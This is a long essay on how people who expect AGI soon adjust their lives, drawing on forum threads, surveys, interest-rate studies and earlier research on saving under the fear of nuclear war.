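Forum users who expected AGI soon disagreed about whether cryonics, freezing the dead for later revival, had become pointless or more important. In *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?*, someone in their twenties took a position in between and worried somewhat less about signing up their parents, who were in their late fifties.

Age and health explain much of the disagreement over whether short timelines make cryonics more useful. If AGI arrives in five years and turns out well, anyone still alive can use the new medicine, so cryonics helps only those who die before then. The chance of dying in that time is roughly 1 percent for a healthy 30-year-old, about 4 percent for a person in their late fifties, and around 30 percent for an 80-year-old. Short timelines therefore make cryonics less useful to the young, who will probably not need it, and more useful to the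 old and the seriously ill. An 80-year-old who dies in 2029 would need to stay frozen for only a few years, rather than for a century in which the company might go bankrupt.

Human extinction would remove the benefit of cryonics at every age, since nobody would be left to maintain the freezers or revive the people in them. Someone certain of extinction has no reason to pay for cryonics, and someone who gives it a 50 percent chance should value cryonics about half as much as they otherwise would. Nobody in the discussion reported signing up or cancelling because of AI, so these are opinions about cryonics more than evidence of changed behaviour.

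### Distress and treatment

For some people, shorter timelines mainly affected their mental health. The Effective Altruism Forum reader who compared the change to a terminal diagnosis also described the uncertainty and feeling relatively alone in suffering from it. Besides counselling, they took antidepressants, which helped.

Another reader there also compared their situation to an illness, putting their risk of dying from AI in the fairly near future somewhere between that of a patient diagnosed with prostate cancer and one diagnosed with colorectal cancer. In the United States, those diseases kill very roughly 3 percent and 35 percent of patients within five years, so this person was badly frightened but did not think they would probably die. They added that everyone else had the same condition and that hardly anyone would take the diagnosis seriously. They had serious mental health problems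 for several months, including worse insomnia, but were doing better by the time they wrote, with occasional flashes of dread.

Other accounts range from mild sadness to severe distress. One person had mostly returned to their usual mood but noticed small flashes of sadness every day. Another had developed what they called "pretty serious mental health issues" from worrying about everyone dying or worse. A third spent a few weeks in a daze after reading a very pessimistic essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky. They later felt "kind of okay about everything", helped by remembering that 20 years still felt like a long time and that many intelligent people they trusted put the chance of doom below 90 percent.

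It is hard to tell how much of this distress AI caused. The person with insomnia had it beforehand. Another reader suspected that seasonal depression and other stresses had partly caused their low motivation, and a LessWrong user who was already anxious estimated that their anxiety had increased by about 30 percent. People who are already anxious or depressed may also find frightening forecasts easier to believe.

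A few people said short timelines made them feel better. One LessWrong user reported that short timelines had greatly improved their mental health, because they had dreaded slow decline in old age and found it more satisfying to imagine everyone dying together. They also partly credited growing older and wiser. Another user found it relaxing to stop caring about long-term politics.

We can't tell from these replies how common distress is among people who expect AGI soon, especially because the person who started the Effective Altruism Forum discussion asked directly about existential terror and ways of coping. Researchers have studied people who learn that they carry a gene for a fatal disease, but there don't appear to be any clinical studies of people distressed by short AGI timelines. A doctor can treat insomnia or depression without such a study or an opinion about when AGI will arrive.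 The reader who was helped by antidepressants didn't report any change in their forecast.

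## Study, careers and spending on the present

Long training is the clearest case of a delayed reward. People who save for ten years can usually withdraw most of the money if they need it early, but someone who trains for ten years to be a surgeon can't exchange the training for anything if machines are doing the operations by then.

### What a long course is worth

Suppose a student is choosing between a two-year course and a ten-year one, earns nothing while studying and plans to stop work 40 years from now. If both occupations are sure to last, the short course leads to 38 years of pay and the long one to 30, so the occupation that needs the long course must pay 27 percent more a year for total earnings to be equal. If AI instead has a 50 percent chance of taking over each occupation within ten years, a student who picks the long course has a 50 percent chance of never practising.

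| Chance that AI takes over the occupation | Average years of pay, two-year course | Average years of pay, ten-year course | Extra yearly pay the long course needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 30 | 27% |
| 50% within ten years, none afterwards | 20.6 | 15 | 37% |
| 50% in every ten years | 11.7 | 6.3 | 85% |

The risk in the first ten years weakens the case for long training only slightly. The long course loses 50 percent of its expected working years and the short one loses 46 percent, so a specialism that pays double is still well worth the time. The risk after qualifying matters more. In the bottom row, an occupation that survives the first ten years has another 50 percent chance of disappearing in the next ten. If the chance were 50 percent in every five years, the long course would have to pay about three times as much as the short one.

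These figures exclude fees and interest, which count against long courses, and the salaries that hospitals pay doctors during specialist training, which count in favour of long courses. They are also based on the assumption that AI is equally likely to take over either occupation, but a student can try to pick one that AI will take over late.

### Picking an occupation that lasts

The Indian doctor who ruled out specialisms that take more than ten years had also considered which ones would still need human doctors. Radiology looked bad because AI was getting good at reading images, and surgery because robots were improving. Psychiatry seemed safer because patients want a human being. The doctor also expected regulators to keep robot surgeons out of hospitals for several years after they became better than the average human surgeon. The doctor could hardly skip specialist training, because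 Indian doctors without a postgraduate degree have far fewer jobs open to them.

Others in *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?* reasoned similarly. A retired software manager of nearly 70 recommended the trades for the grandchildren, expecting that robots would lag behind AI and that nobody would invest in a robotic plumber. A programmer had given up learning two programming languages for fun, feeling there was now time only for higher priorities.

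People who build AI seem to have little advice for ordinary teenagers. Jasmine Sun, a journalist who covers the industry, told Qureshi in a podcast interview recorded in June 2026 that she had been asking researchers at the leading companies what they would advise a normal 17-year-old. She meant one who gets Bs and doesn't think about AI much. Almost all had no idea. They expected few jobs to be left for such a person and called it a scary time. The interviews were off the record and Sun gives no count, so this is one reporter's impression, though she heard the same from libertarians, leftists and people with no interest in politics.

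The researchers may also be too gloomy about other people's work. In Truex's *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass?*, Sun argues that they generalise from programming, which is unusually easy to automate. Programmers have put vast amounts of code online for AI to learn from, and a computer can check whether a program runs. Much of what a nurse or a salesperson knows was never written down, and both jobs require dealing with people face to face. If she is right, a 17-year-old has better options than the researchers could think of.

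Students have started to change subjects. Fortune (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs analysis in which enrolment in computer science and in computer programming each fell by more than 10 percent in the 2025–26 academic year, while healthcare and engineering grew by about 3 percent on average. Enrolment data are much better evidence than a forum thread because they include students who would never post in one. But they are evidence of a different belief from expecting AGI within a few years. A student who drops programming for nursing presumably expects nursing to remain a paid job for decades, and may simply have noticed that software companies were hiring fewer graduates.

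### Leaving university

A few students have left university altogether. Alice Blair enrolled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023 and later dropped out. She told Forbes that she was "concerned I might not be alive to graduate because of AGI." Landymore's *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone* reports that she expected human extinction in a large majority of scenarios, became a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety and had no plans to return.

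Nikola Jurkovic, a Harvard alumnus who had been active in the university's AI safety club, gave Forbes a reason to leave college early that doesn't depend on a risk of death. If AI will automate a person's career by the end of the decade, each year in college shortens that career by a year. He thought full automation of the economy was perhaps five or six years away. If it takes six years, a student with two years of study left could work for six years by leaving now or four by staying. Leaving early helps only if someone will hire the student without a degree and the degree wouldn't have made those four years much more productive. Blair had found such an employer. So had Adam Kaufman, who left Harvard to work on deceptive behaviour in AI systems at Redwood Research, according to the personal blog post *No Fate But What We Make*.

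That post describes "a rare dropout wave" at the two universities but names only Blair and Kaufman. Both took jobs at organisations that work on AI safety, and they might have wanted those jobs anyway. Landymore notes that many other students were dropping out to join AI start-ups, but the prospect of making money would be enough reason to do that.

Jurkovic had set out his advice more fully in *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, a post in which he gave 2027 as his median date for AGI. He told readers to "speedrun everything". He suggested that anyone planning to spend a year at an unimportant company to look employable to an AGI company later should consider applying to the AGI company now. This is good advice even for people with long timelines if the first job is only a stepping stone, since the worst that can happen is a rejection.

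Leaving a degree is a bigger step to base on a forecast, and Jurkovic's own forecast has changed twice. In February 2026 he added a note putting his median at the end of 2029, because his predictions for 2025 had been somewhat too bullish. On 17 November he moved it back to around the end of 2027. A student following his dates would have had good reason to stay in a two-year master's in the spring and to leave it in the autumn.

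Some forecasters prefer to plan for the whole range of possible dates. *Monday AI Radar 18* reports that the philosopher Toby Ord puts 80 percent of his probability on dates between 3 and 100 years away. Someone who shares that view and wants to make AI safer can't tell whether to start work at once or spend six years on a doctorate. One sensible response is for some people to start now and others to study first, which helps the field but doesn't tell any one student which to choose.

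### Moving into AI safety

The most common large change believers report is a new job. A particle physicist on LessWrong was moving into alignment research, partly for altruistic reasons and partly to keep themselves and their friends alive. Someone on the Effective Altruism Forum had dropped projects that seemed too slow to affect AI. A parent on the same forum spends two-thirds of their time in San Francisco for work, away from their family in Boston.

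Switching to a career in AI is weaker evidence of belief in near-term AGI than it seems, because the work is interesting and often well paid. Irpan (2024), explaining his switch to AI safety, argues that the best time to have an impact is earlier than the public thinks, but he also writes that he isn't calculating expected utility and that getting AI agents to choose good actions is "just a problem I'm really interested in." The parent's case is more persuasive, because interest in the work alone is unlikely to make someone take a job on the other side of the country from their child.

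A person can also change career completely and leave the rest of their life alone. When Yanni asked LessWrong users who expected AGI soon what they had changed besides their careers and donations, one replied that in 2021 they had dropped everything and crossed the Pacific to join Anthropic. But they advised against almost everything on Yanni's list of possible changes. They wrote that AGI might not change everything soon, and that people should save for retirement, not smoke and "live a life you think is worth living." This advice is consistent with the move, which could do some good if AGI was close and little harm if it wasn't. Not saving for retirement would do serious harm if AGI wasn't close, and wouldn't help if it was.

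Short timelines also affect how people in the field work. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes researchers put off by the time it takes to write academic papers. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, explains that someone who expects AGI to take off within two years may feel they can't be "standing around writing." The hurry may also harm people's personal lives. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, a 2026 forum post, says burnout and difficulty switching off seem to be real problems, and its writer is only now starting to study how the work affects relationships with family, partners and old friends.

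### Earning before it is too late

Other people respond to the same forecast by trying to get rich, because they fear becoming part of a "permanent underclass". Sun describes the fear that AI will do everything workers can do, better and for less, so nobody will be able to earn their way up. People who own capital would rent machines and grow richer, while everyone else would live on welfare or do menial physical work. A post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, imagines descendants who matter only because an uncle was once on the technical staff at OpenAI.

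Sun told Truex that the phrase is in many ways a meme, and that she doesn't think most people in Silicon Valley sincerely believe it. But she often hears people in their twenties say they have to take a particular job to escape the underclass. *The Permanent Grind Class* describes something similar. People there usually raised the idea as a joke, but turned out to be working harder than they ever had because they thought even a small chance of its being true was reason enough.

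Even a small chance that AGI creates an underclass could be reason enough to hurry to earn money, if a few more years of high pay would really keep someone out of it. Whether they would depends, as in Caleb Maresca's model, on how closely control of AI follows wealth. Technology companies have also laid people off, so young engineers who once expected six-figure salaries at 22 have reason to hurry whatever they think of AGI.

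Some of the alarm has spread without evidence. A Wall Street Journal column carried by To Vima quotes Sheridan Clayborne, a young man in the start-up scene, who called this "the last chance to build generational wealth." Weeks after he said it, posts on several social networks falsely attributed a very similar warning to Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia.

The same outlook can make a person stop trying. One of Yanni's respondents had burned out, quit their job and become long-term unemployed. They thought the future was getting harder to comprehend and that no personal quest would let you "claw your way from the damned into the elect." Burnout alone might explain why they quit, but perhaps not why they had no interest in another job.

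### Spending now

*Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI*, a 2026 LessWrong post by an academic who thinks AGI is more likely than not to arrive before 2030, first advises readers to "take the Italy trip." The post argues that if AGI goes well, people will be so much richer that the money saved by staying at home will hardly matter, and if it goes badly, they may be dead. It concludes that people in their thirties or younger will usually do better to spend a dollar today than after 2050.

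The conclusion is more fragile than it sounds. Take a 30-year-old who sees a 40 percent chance of death, a 40 percent chance of being ten times richer and a 20 percent chance of the ordinary future. Assume that a dollar means a tenth as much to someone ten times richer, and that savings grow by 5 percent a year above inflation. A dollar kept for 25 years becomes $3.39, and is worth on average

3.39 × (0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.81

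of a dollar spent today, so the person should go to Italy. With a 30 percent chance of the ordinary future, and the rest split evenly between death and riches, the figure rises to 1.13 and they should stay at home.

Readers also pointed out futures that the argument leaves out. One wanted to build up capital before wages fell to nothing, especially outside the United States, where governments would have no big AI companies to tax. The post's writer answered that most readers wouldn't have time to save enough to live on. The first reader replied that some savings would still let them live longer than none. Another commenter thought that if people came to live enormously long lives, even a tiny loss of later wealth could outweigh almost anything they might buy now, but that money might also be worth nothing by then.

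People report fairly modest pleasures. The person on the Effective Altruism Forum who had sought counselling was throwing more parties for loved ones. LessWrong users described asking out their crushes, trying cannabis and alcohol, and writing short stories while human ones might still be worth reading. One who saw a decent chance of dying within ten years had got back together with a partner of about a decade and was giving more to charity. Many of these replies date from 2022, when people with no view on AI were also travelling and socialising more after the pandemic. In *Mourning a life without AI*, Jurkovic, who lives in a fairly warm place, describes looking at his only pair of winter boots and thinking he would probably never buy another.

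Expecting AGI soon doesn't always lead people to spend more. One of Yanni's respondents, who had assumed since 2015 that superintelligence would arrive by 2030, lived as cheaply as possible so they would need little income while doing research. Jurkovic advises people in AI safety to stay out of debt, because governments may take over the work and require security clearances.

People also disagree about whether expecting AGI soon is a reason to spend more time with older relatives. *Eleven Practical Ways* recommends putting grandparents first, since many will die before medicine can save them, while the young will have centuries to go hiking. A LessWrong user who doubted that AGI was around the corner wrote that if they believed in it, they would probably see less of their ageing relatives, because AGI could cure mortality and give them far more time together later. Assuming AGI doesn't kill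 them both, the first view makes more sense for a grandmother of 90 and the second for a mother of 55.

### Shelters

A few people are preparing for disaster. One is the AI researcher who avoids relationships, whom Business Insider called Henry in August 2025. He saw a roughly 50 percent chance that AI would begin to threaten humanity within a few years. He was giving away a third of his income and planned to build a shelter for under $10,000. According to *Are They Warning Us, or Selling Fear?*, Holistic News' summary of the Business Insider article, he wanted high-quality air filters and three years' worth of food to survive germs created by AI or with its help.

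Building a shelter only makes sense if some people could survive the disaster, so someone certain of death wouldn't build one. The Indian doctor wrote of a hostile AI, "You can’t hide, and if you run, you’ll just die tired." An AI trying to kill every human could presumably get past a shelter's air filter. Henry's plan makes sense against an engineered pandemic, which might kill most people without anything hunting down the survivors.

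Someone can justify building a shelter without being very confident that they'll need it. US government agencies value preventing one death at very roughly $13 million when they assess safety rules. By that standard, a $10,000 shelter is worth building if it has a 1-in-1,300 chance of saving its owner's life. Henry's donations are probably better evidence of his beliefs, since he gives up a third of his income every year.

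Some of the people who warn about these disasters also sell protection from them. Ulrik Horn founded Fønix, which offers shelters for $39,000. He expects AI to be able to create "mirror life" within five to ten years. Mirror organisms would be built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones, and human immune systems might not recognise them. Nobody knows how long mirror bacteria would remain dangerous outdoors, so three years of food might not be enough. James Norris has built what he calls a survival sanctuary in Southeast Asia and helps others set up their own.

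The best-known plan is a bunker that Ilya Sutskever told colleagues about while he was OpenAI's chief scientist, according to a book by the journalist Karen Hao (cited in Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025). A researcher who was there told Hao that Sutskever belonged to a group who believed building AGI would "bring about a rapture." Sutskever has since left OpenAI, and there is no public sign that the company ever built the bunker.

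## What surveys and interest rates show

Surveys and bond prices cover far more people than interviews and forum threads, but they offer only indirect evidence. No survey described so far recorded both when its respondents expect AGI and how they save, plan their families or look after their health.

One survey came fairly close to testing whether beliefs about AI change people's plans. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, researchers questioned the same 89 people before and after a talk at Harvard, and the average estimate of the risk from AI rose by about six percentage points. They also asked about people's confidence, occupation, prior knowledge and whether the risk should be a global priority, but not about pensions or other personal plans. The polling was anonymous, so the researchers can't easily go back and ask whether anyone changed their plans.

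LessWrong, the blog Astral Codex Ten and the effective altruism movement survey their own communities, which include many people who expect AGI within a few years. Those surveys are the most promising place to compare these people's plans with other people's. The comparison would need to match people by age and income. Even then, any difference in saving may arise because people who dislike saving find it easier to believe that AGI is near.

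### Workers who fear losing their jobs to AI

The best representative data on AI and saving come from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, part of the US central bank. *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations* (Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler, 2026) uses employed respondents' answers to a national survey of about 1,300 household heads, conducted in December 2024 and again in December 2025. The share of these workers who expected to save a smaller part of their earnings in the coming year rose from 11 percent to 21 percent.

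Over the same year, the share of workers who feared losing their own job to AI rose from 5 percent to just over 10 percent, according to *Worker survey*, a Boston Fed news release. In both years, workers with this fear were more likely than others to expect to save less. The gap was about 8 percentage points after the researchers adjusted for income, other personal circumstances and whether the person's saving rate had already fallen the year before.

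However, fear of AI can explain very little of the overall rise. The share of the workforce with this fear was about 5 percentage points higher in 2025, and having it made a person 8 points more likely to expect to save less. Multiplying the two gives 0.4 points of the 10-point rise.

The 8-point gap is surprising, because precautionary saving should make worried workers save more, as the Indian doctor and David Thorstad were doing.

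Many of the worried workers may have had no money left to save. In 2025, about 41 percent of all workers said they could no longer afford the goods and services they had bought the year before. Of those, 35 percent expected to save less, compared with 11 percent of other workers. When the researchers accounted for this, the effect of AI fears became slightly smaller and less certain, and the effect of being able to afford less was about twice as large as that of AI fears. Workers with both problems were the most likely to expect to save less.

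The wording of the question may also hide some precautionary saving. The researchers asked whether people would save a lower share next year than this year. Someone who had saved hard in 2025 and expected to be laid off in 2026 would say yes, even though this pattern of saving is optimal under the theory. The researchers also defined saving as money neither spent nor invested. A worker who moved money from a bank account into AI shares, as the computer science student on the Effective Altruism Forum planned to do, could therefore have counted as saving less.

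The number of worried people was also small. If two-thirds of the household heads had jobs, about 40 of them feared losing those jobs to AI in 2024, and about 90 in 2025. That is enough to suggest a difference between worried workers and others, but too few to say much about smaller groups. The researchers found that worried men and worried workers over 45 were especially likely to expect to save less, but they advise caution about some of their more detailed comparisons because so few people were in each group.

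Even a much larger survey of this kind would provide little evidence about people who expect AGI. Illustrators can lose work to today's image generators, and call-centre workers to today's chatbots, even if no machine can do nearly all intellectual work. In the 2025 survey, 60 percent of workers expected AI to cause layoffs or shrink employment in their industry, but many economists with long AGI timelines expect this too. Someone who thought AI would kill everyone or make everyone rich might not report worrying about losing their job.

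An experiment can show more clearly whether a belief changes what people intend to do. *Expecting job replacement by GenAI* (Aoki, Park and colleagues, 2025) surveyed full-time employees in the United States and Japan in May and June 2024. The researchers told one randomly chosen group that AI could replace 14 percent of current jobs and another that it could replace 47 percent. People in both countries changed their forecasts. Japanese workers who came to expect more job losses also became more willing to use AI at work. American workers expected weaker demand for labour, but were no more willing to use AI or learn about it.

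The American result suggests that people can accept a new forecast about AI without planning to act on it. But the respondents had read only one sentence from an unnamed study, with no date, and had a few minutes to think. The people who reorganised their lives around AGI had usually been reading about it for years.

### The newsletter poll

Business Insider polled its newsletter readers after Elon Musk's advice in January 2026. *Trust AI enough to bet your retirement?* reports that 6 percent of the roughly 200 who replied, or about 12 people, said they weren't worried about retirement and would let AI handle the future.

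We can learn almost nothing from the poll about how common either view is, because readers chose whether to answer. Some may also have read Business Insider's expert advice first. Its *Do you trust AI enough to stop saving for retirement?* presents relying on AI as a gamble, and seven specialists told the outlet that Americans should be saving more.

The bigger problem is that readers could expect AGI soon and still vote to keep saving. As in the life-cycle example, even someone who thinks their savings will probably be useless can have good reason to keep some. So the 94 percent who stuck with their savings plans could include many people who expect AGI soon, and the other 6 percent could include people who were never going to save much.

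### Why belief in AGI should raise interest rates

Interest rates avoid some of these problems because they depend on what people do with their money. If many investors saved less because they expected to die or become very rich soon, borrowers would have to offer higher interest to attract lenders. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish set out this test in January 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum.

The test uses real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. In the simplest version of the theory,

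r = ρ + γ·g

where r is the real interest rate and g is the yearly growth in what people can spend. As in the life-cycle model, γ measures how much people dislike low spending. The remaining term, ρ (rho), measures how much less people value money next year than money now, and it includes the chance that they will be dead.

Abundance raises the interest rate by raising growth, g. With γ at 1 and ρ at 1 percent, growth of 2 percent a year gives an interest rate of 3 percent. If AI raised growth to 30 percent, the rate would be 31 percent.

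Expecting extinction raises the interest rate through ρ, the rate at which people discount future well-being. Suppose a lender thinks there is a 50 percent chance that everyone will die within the year. If their income will otherwise stay the same, they need to be promised $20 in a year for every $10 they lend, which is an interest rate of 100 percent.

Chow and colleagues then calculated how much different AI timelines should raise the rate on a 30-year loan. They assumed a 15 percent chance that transformative AI would kill everyone and an 85 percent chance that it would raise economic growth to 30 percent a year.

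| Chance of transformative AI | Predicted rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 percentage points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 points |
| 50% within ten years | 6.5 points |
| 50% within five years | 13 points |

The last row is easy to check roughly. A 50 percent chance within five years is about 13 percent a year. If AI will make savings nearly worthless when it arrives, whether by killing the savers or by making them rich, lenders want about 13 percent a year in extra interest. Because savings lose nearly all their value either way, the rate hardly depends on which outcome lenders expect. In the 45 percent case, changing the chance of extinction from zero to certainty raises the predicted rate only from 5.8 to 6.3 percent. High rates could therefore show that investors expected drastic change, but not whether they expected wealth or extinction.

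Actual rates were far below these levels. The American 30-year real rate ended 2022 at 1.6 percent, below even the 2.8 percent the model gives for a world with no chance of transformative AI. In the autumn of 2021, Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at minus 2.4 percent, so the buyers accepted a guaranteed loss of purchasing power to have money in 2071. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or investors were badly mistaken. They thought investors gave very little weight to transformative AI arriving within ten years.

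### Rates since 2022

The US 30-year real interest rate was roughly 2.5 percent for most of 2025, about a percentage point higher than at the end of 2022. That increase is close to the one predicted for a 20 percent chance of transformative AI by 2043, but it has other possible causes, including heavy government borrowing. The AI boom can also raise rates without anyone expecting AGI. Horwich (2026) explains in *How is AI influencing interest rates?* that companies building data centres compete with other borrowers for money, though weak housing investment has offset this so far.

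A one-point rise is far below the 13 points that would accompany a five-year timeline. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's hopes for growth weren't showing up in interest rates.

Investors may not expect even a large ordinary boom. For about eight years from the mid-1990s, output per hour in the United States rose 3.6 percent a year, up from 1.7 percent. Based on that period, Klein (2026) judges in *AI, Productivity, and Rates* that real interest rates in August 2026 were lower than they would be if AI were about to produce lasting productivity gains. The 1990s boom was far smaller than growth of 30 percent a year.

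### What bonds do when new models come out

Another approach is to check whether interest rates move when investors learn something new about AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) studies the yields on US government bonds, the interest rates investors earn by holding them. The version revised in July 2026 covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model.

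On average, yields on some bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points around the release of a new AI model and stayed lower for about six weeks. Under the simple theory, yields should have risen if the releases made investors expect AGI sooner. Inflation-protected bonds showed the same pattern, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation.

To test whether this was luck, Andrews and Farboodi picked random dates in the same years 5,000 times and measured how yields changed around them. From 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after, changes as large as the real ones would arise by chance about 4 percent of the time. With 30 days on each side, the figure was 13 percent, which is weak evidence against luck.

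They also sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. The volunteers' median date for general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13. The fall in yields came almost entirely from the 17 that seemed to show faster progress. For these, the probability of getting such a result by chance was under 1 percent with the shorter period and 4 percent with the longer one.

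Removing any one release made little difference to the finding, and neither Federal Reserve meetings nor economic news seemed to explain it. The main weakness is that labs released models so often that the periods studied overlap. Sixteen of the 30 release dates fall in 2025, and the longer period around each date lasts about a quarter of a year, so about four of these periods overlapped on an average day in 2025. Andrews and Farboodi separate the releases' effects statistically, but only by assuming that different releases affect yields in much the same way.

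Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields fell around releases of closed models, which a company keeps on its own computers, but rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download. He found no clear pattern when he combined the two kinds. Andrews and Farboodi studied labs whose main models are closed, though they found similar results after adding Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models were open. The effect on yields may therefore depend on who investors expect will profit from AI as well as on how capable it is.

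### What falling yields could mean

In the simple theory, yields fall when investors expect slower growth or think extinction or abundance is less likely. Andrews and Farboodi calculated how large these changes in belief would have to be. If growth were the whole explanation, each release would have lowered expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points. Over 30 releases, as AI improved, investors would have lowered their growth forecasts by almost 1.5 points, which is most of the growth they could expect from a normal economy.

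The other explanation is no easier to believe. The 30 releases would together have lowered investors' estimate of the yearly chance of extinction or abundance by 2.9 percentage points. Their estimate would therefore have started at 2.9 percent or higher, which implies a probability of at least roughly 60 percent within 30 years. They would then have had to abandon this belief between 2022 and 2025, while many AI researchers were becoming more convinced of it.

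Andrews and Farboodi found these numbers surprisingly large and considered other explanations. One comes from a newer paper by Caleb Maresca, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In this model, AI speeds up growth but mainly benefits owners of risky assets such as shares. Everyone else may become poorer as their work loses value, so they want safe savings and will accept very little interest on them. Growth rises from 2 to 11 percent a year while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. On this account, falling yields are a sign that bond buyers take AI seriously and are preparing for disruption.

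Maresca's earlier model, in which households compete for control of AI labour, gives the opposite result for interest rates. Short-term rates rise to between 10 and 16 percent, because lenders want to be paid for giving up capital that could win them a larger share of that labour. Yet households save far more than usual. Neither high nor low interest rates would therefore prove whether people had stopped saving because of AI.

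Rich people's saving could also explain the fall in yields. If good news about AI makes wealthy shareholders richer, and they save more of each extra dollar than other people do, some of that money will go into bonds and push yields down. This could happen even if nobody expects a poorer future.

Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, propose that faster growth would raise tax revenue and make government debt safer, so investors would accept lower interest rates. If investors had suddenly become more confident of being repaid, the price of insurance against a US government default should probably have fallen, but it showed no strong pattern around the releases.

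It is hard to choose between these explanations. Andrews and Farboodi have reasonable evidence that bond investors react to AI progress, but they don't show that investors expect AGI within a few years, and the direction of the effect doesn't support the idea that investors are saving less because of it.

Share prices are also inconclusive. The main American share index and the share price of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, did not respond consistently to the releases. The high price of AI shares is hard to interpret, because frightened investors may be buying them as the kind of insurance that Chen describes.

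### Reasons to doubt the test

If investors who expect disruption save more and those who expect extinction or abundance save less, the effects could offset each other. Interest rates might then barely change even if everyone expected AGI.

Growth could also make people want to save if it brought new things to buy. Marginal Revolution objects that economic growth "is not really one thing", and Andrews and Farboodi note that in some models a growing variety of goods can keep interest rates flat or lower them. Someone who expects AI to produce a treatment for ageing might save a great deal because they can't buy one today, while someone who expects it to produce more food and clothing has little reason to save for them.

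Investors may also believe the forecasts without acting on them. A fund manager can privately expect AGI by 2031 and still buy 30-year bonds because clients have asked for them. People who plan only for futures in which money matters, as Jeff Kaufman used to, will keep saving even if they think those futures are unlikely. Low rates are evidence that wealthy people haven't greatly changed how they save, but much weaker evidence about whether they expect AGI soon.

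The most serious limitation of interest rates as evidence of how believers live is that few believers have enough money to affect them much. Even if every AI safety researcher stopped saving, the effect on the bond market would be too small to notice. Chow and colleagues describe asset prices as, very roughly, an average of investors' views weighted by their wealth. People with five-year timelines would add 13 percentage points to the interest rate if they owned all wealth. If they owned 1 percent and everyone else ignored AI, they would add about 0.13 points, and if they owned 10 percent, they would add 1.3. By comparison, the 30-year real rate rose by 2 points in 2022 alone, mainly because of inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy.

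Chow and colleagues' partial answer is that a few well-informed investors can move prices by betting against everyone else. If rates rose by 3 percentage points, a fund of long-dated inflation-protected bonds could lose about 60 percent of its value, and anyone who had bet against it would make a large profit. They report that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has written publicly that he was betting against 30-year government bonds.

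But the bet pays only if other investors change their minds while money is still useful. People who think AI will kill everyone without much warning would see no chance of collecting, and those who foresee abundance would expect the payout just as money stopped mattering. Believers' bets are also likely to be small relative to the bond market. If 10,000 of them each put in $100,000, the total would be $1 billion, or about 0.006 percent of the $17 trillion in US government bonds that private investors held when Chow and colleagues wrote.

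Borrowing is another way to act on a short timeline, and it can make sense even if other investors never come to expect AGI soon. A person who expects to be dead or rich before a loan comes due has little reason to worry about repaying it. Chow and colleagues suggest that philanthropists could borrow to pay for AI safety work now. Ordinary households would find this harder, because banks charge them much higher interest than investors charge the government, and they would still owe the money if life went on as usual.

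## Earlier groups who expected a short future

Long before AGI, people had other reasons to expect a short future. Many feared nuclear war, some believed a preacher who named the day the world would end, and others knew they might carry the gene for a fatal disease. Economists have studied how each group behaved, usually with better comparisons than anyone has yet made for AGI.

### Fear of nuclear war

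In a 1963 poll, 89 percent of Americans put their chances of surviving a nuclear war at 50–50 or worse. In December 1981, 76 percent told pollsters that war was likely within a few years. The economist Joel Slemrod's *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War* (1982) cites these polls and examines whether such fears made Americans save less. In his model, a nuclear war kills a person and all their heirs. This removes the two main reasons to save, which are providing for old age and leaving an inheritance, so people who think war is more likely should spend more now.

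No pollster had consistently asked the same question about war since the 1940s, so Slemrod used the Doomsday Clock, which the editors of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* move closer to midnight when they think nuclear war is more likely. Between 1948 and 1979, it ranged from two to twelve minutes to midnight. He compared each year's setting with the share of income that American households and companies saved, allowing for income, wealth and unemployment. A move from twelve minutes to two was associated with a fall of 1.7 percentage points in the saving rate, which averaged 10.2 percent.

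The size of that fall is believable. Slemrod checked it with a simple life-cycle model in which people work for one period of about thirty years and then live off their savings. If the chance of dying in a nuclear war before the second period rises by 10 percentage points, the share of earnings that people save falls by 3.1 points if γ is 1, 2 points if γ is 2, and 0.8 points if γ is 5. A fall of 1.7 points would therefore fit a rise in perceived risk of roughly 5 to 10 points if γ is 1 or 2.

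It is much less clear that fear caused the fall. The clock changed only eight times in those 32 years, so anything else that differed between the 1950s and the mid-1960s could have produced the same pattern. The clock also stood further from midnight in the 1970s than in the 1950s, yet Americans saved no more. Slemrod points out that both sides had far more weapons by then, and he built a second index that combines the clock with the size of the Soviet arsenal. With that index, a move from nine minutes to four at 1979 weapon levels goes with a fall of 3.9 points. The adjustment is reasonable, but trying a second index on such a short record also makes a chance fit more likely.

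Slemrod (1986), in *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, tried several measures of the threat and again found that saving was lower when the danger seemed greater. The 1990s fit this pattern less well. In 1991 the editors moved the Doomsday Clock back to 17 minutes to midnight, the furthest it had ever been, yet American households saved less and less over the rest of the decade. Rising share prices may explain the decline, but if so, an ordinary stock market boom was enough to hide any effect the end of the Cold War had on saving.

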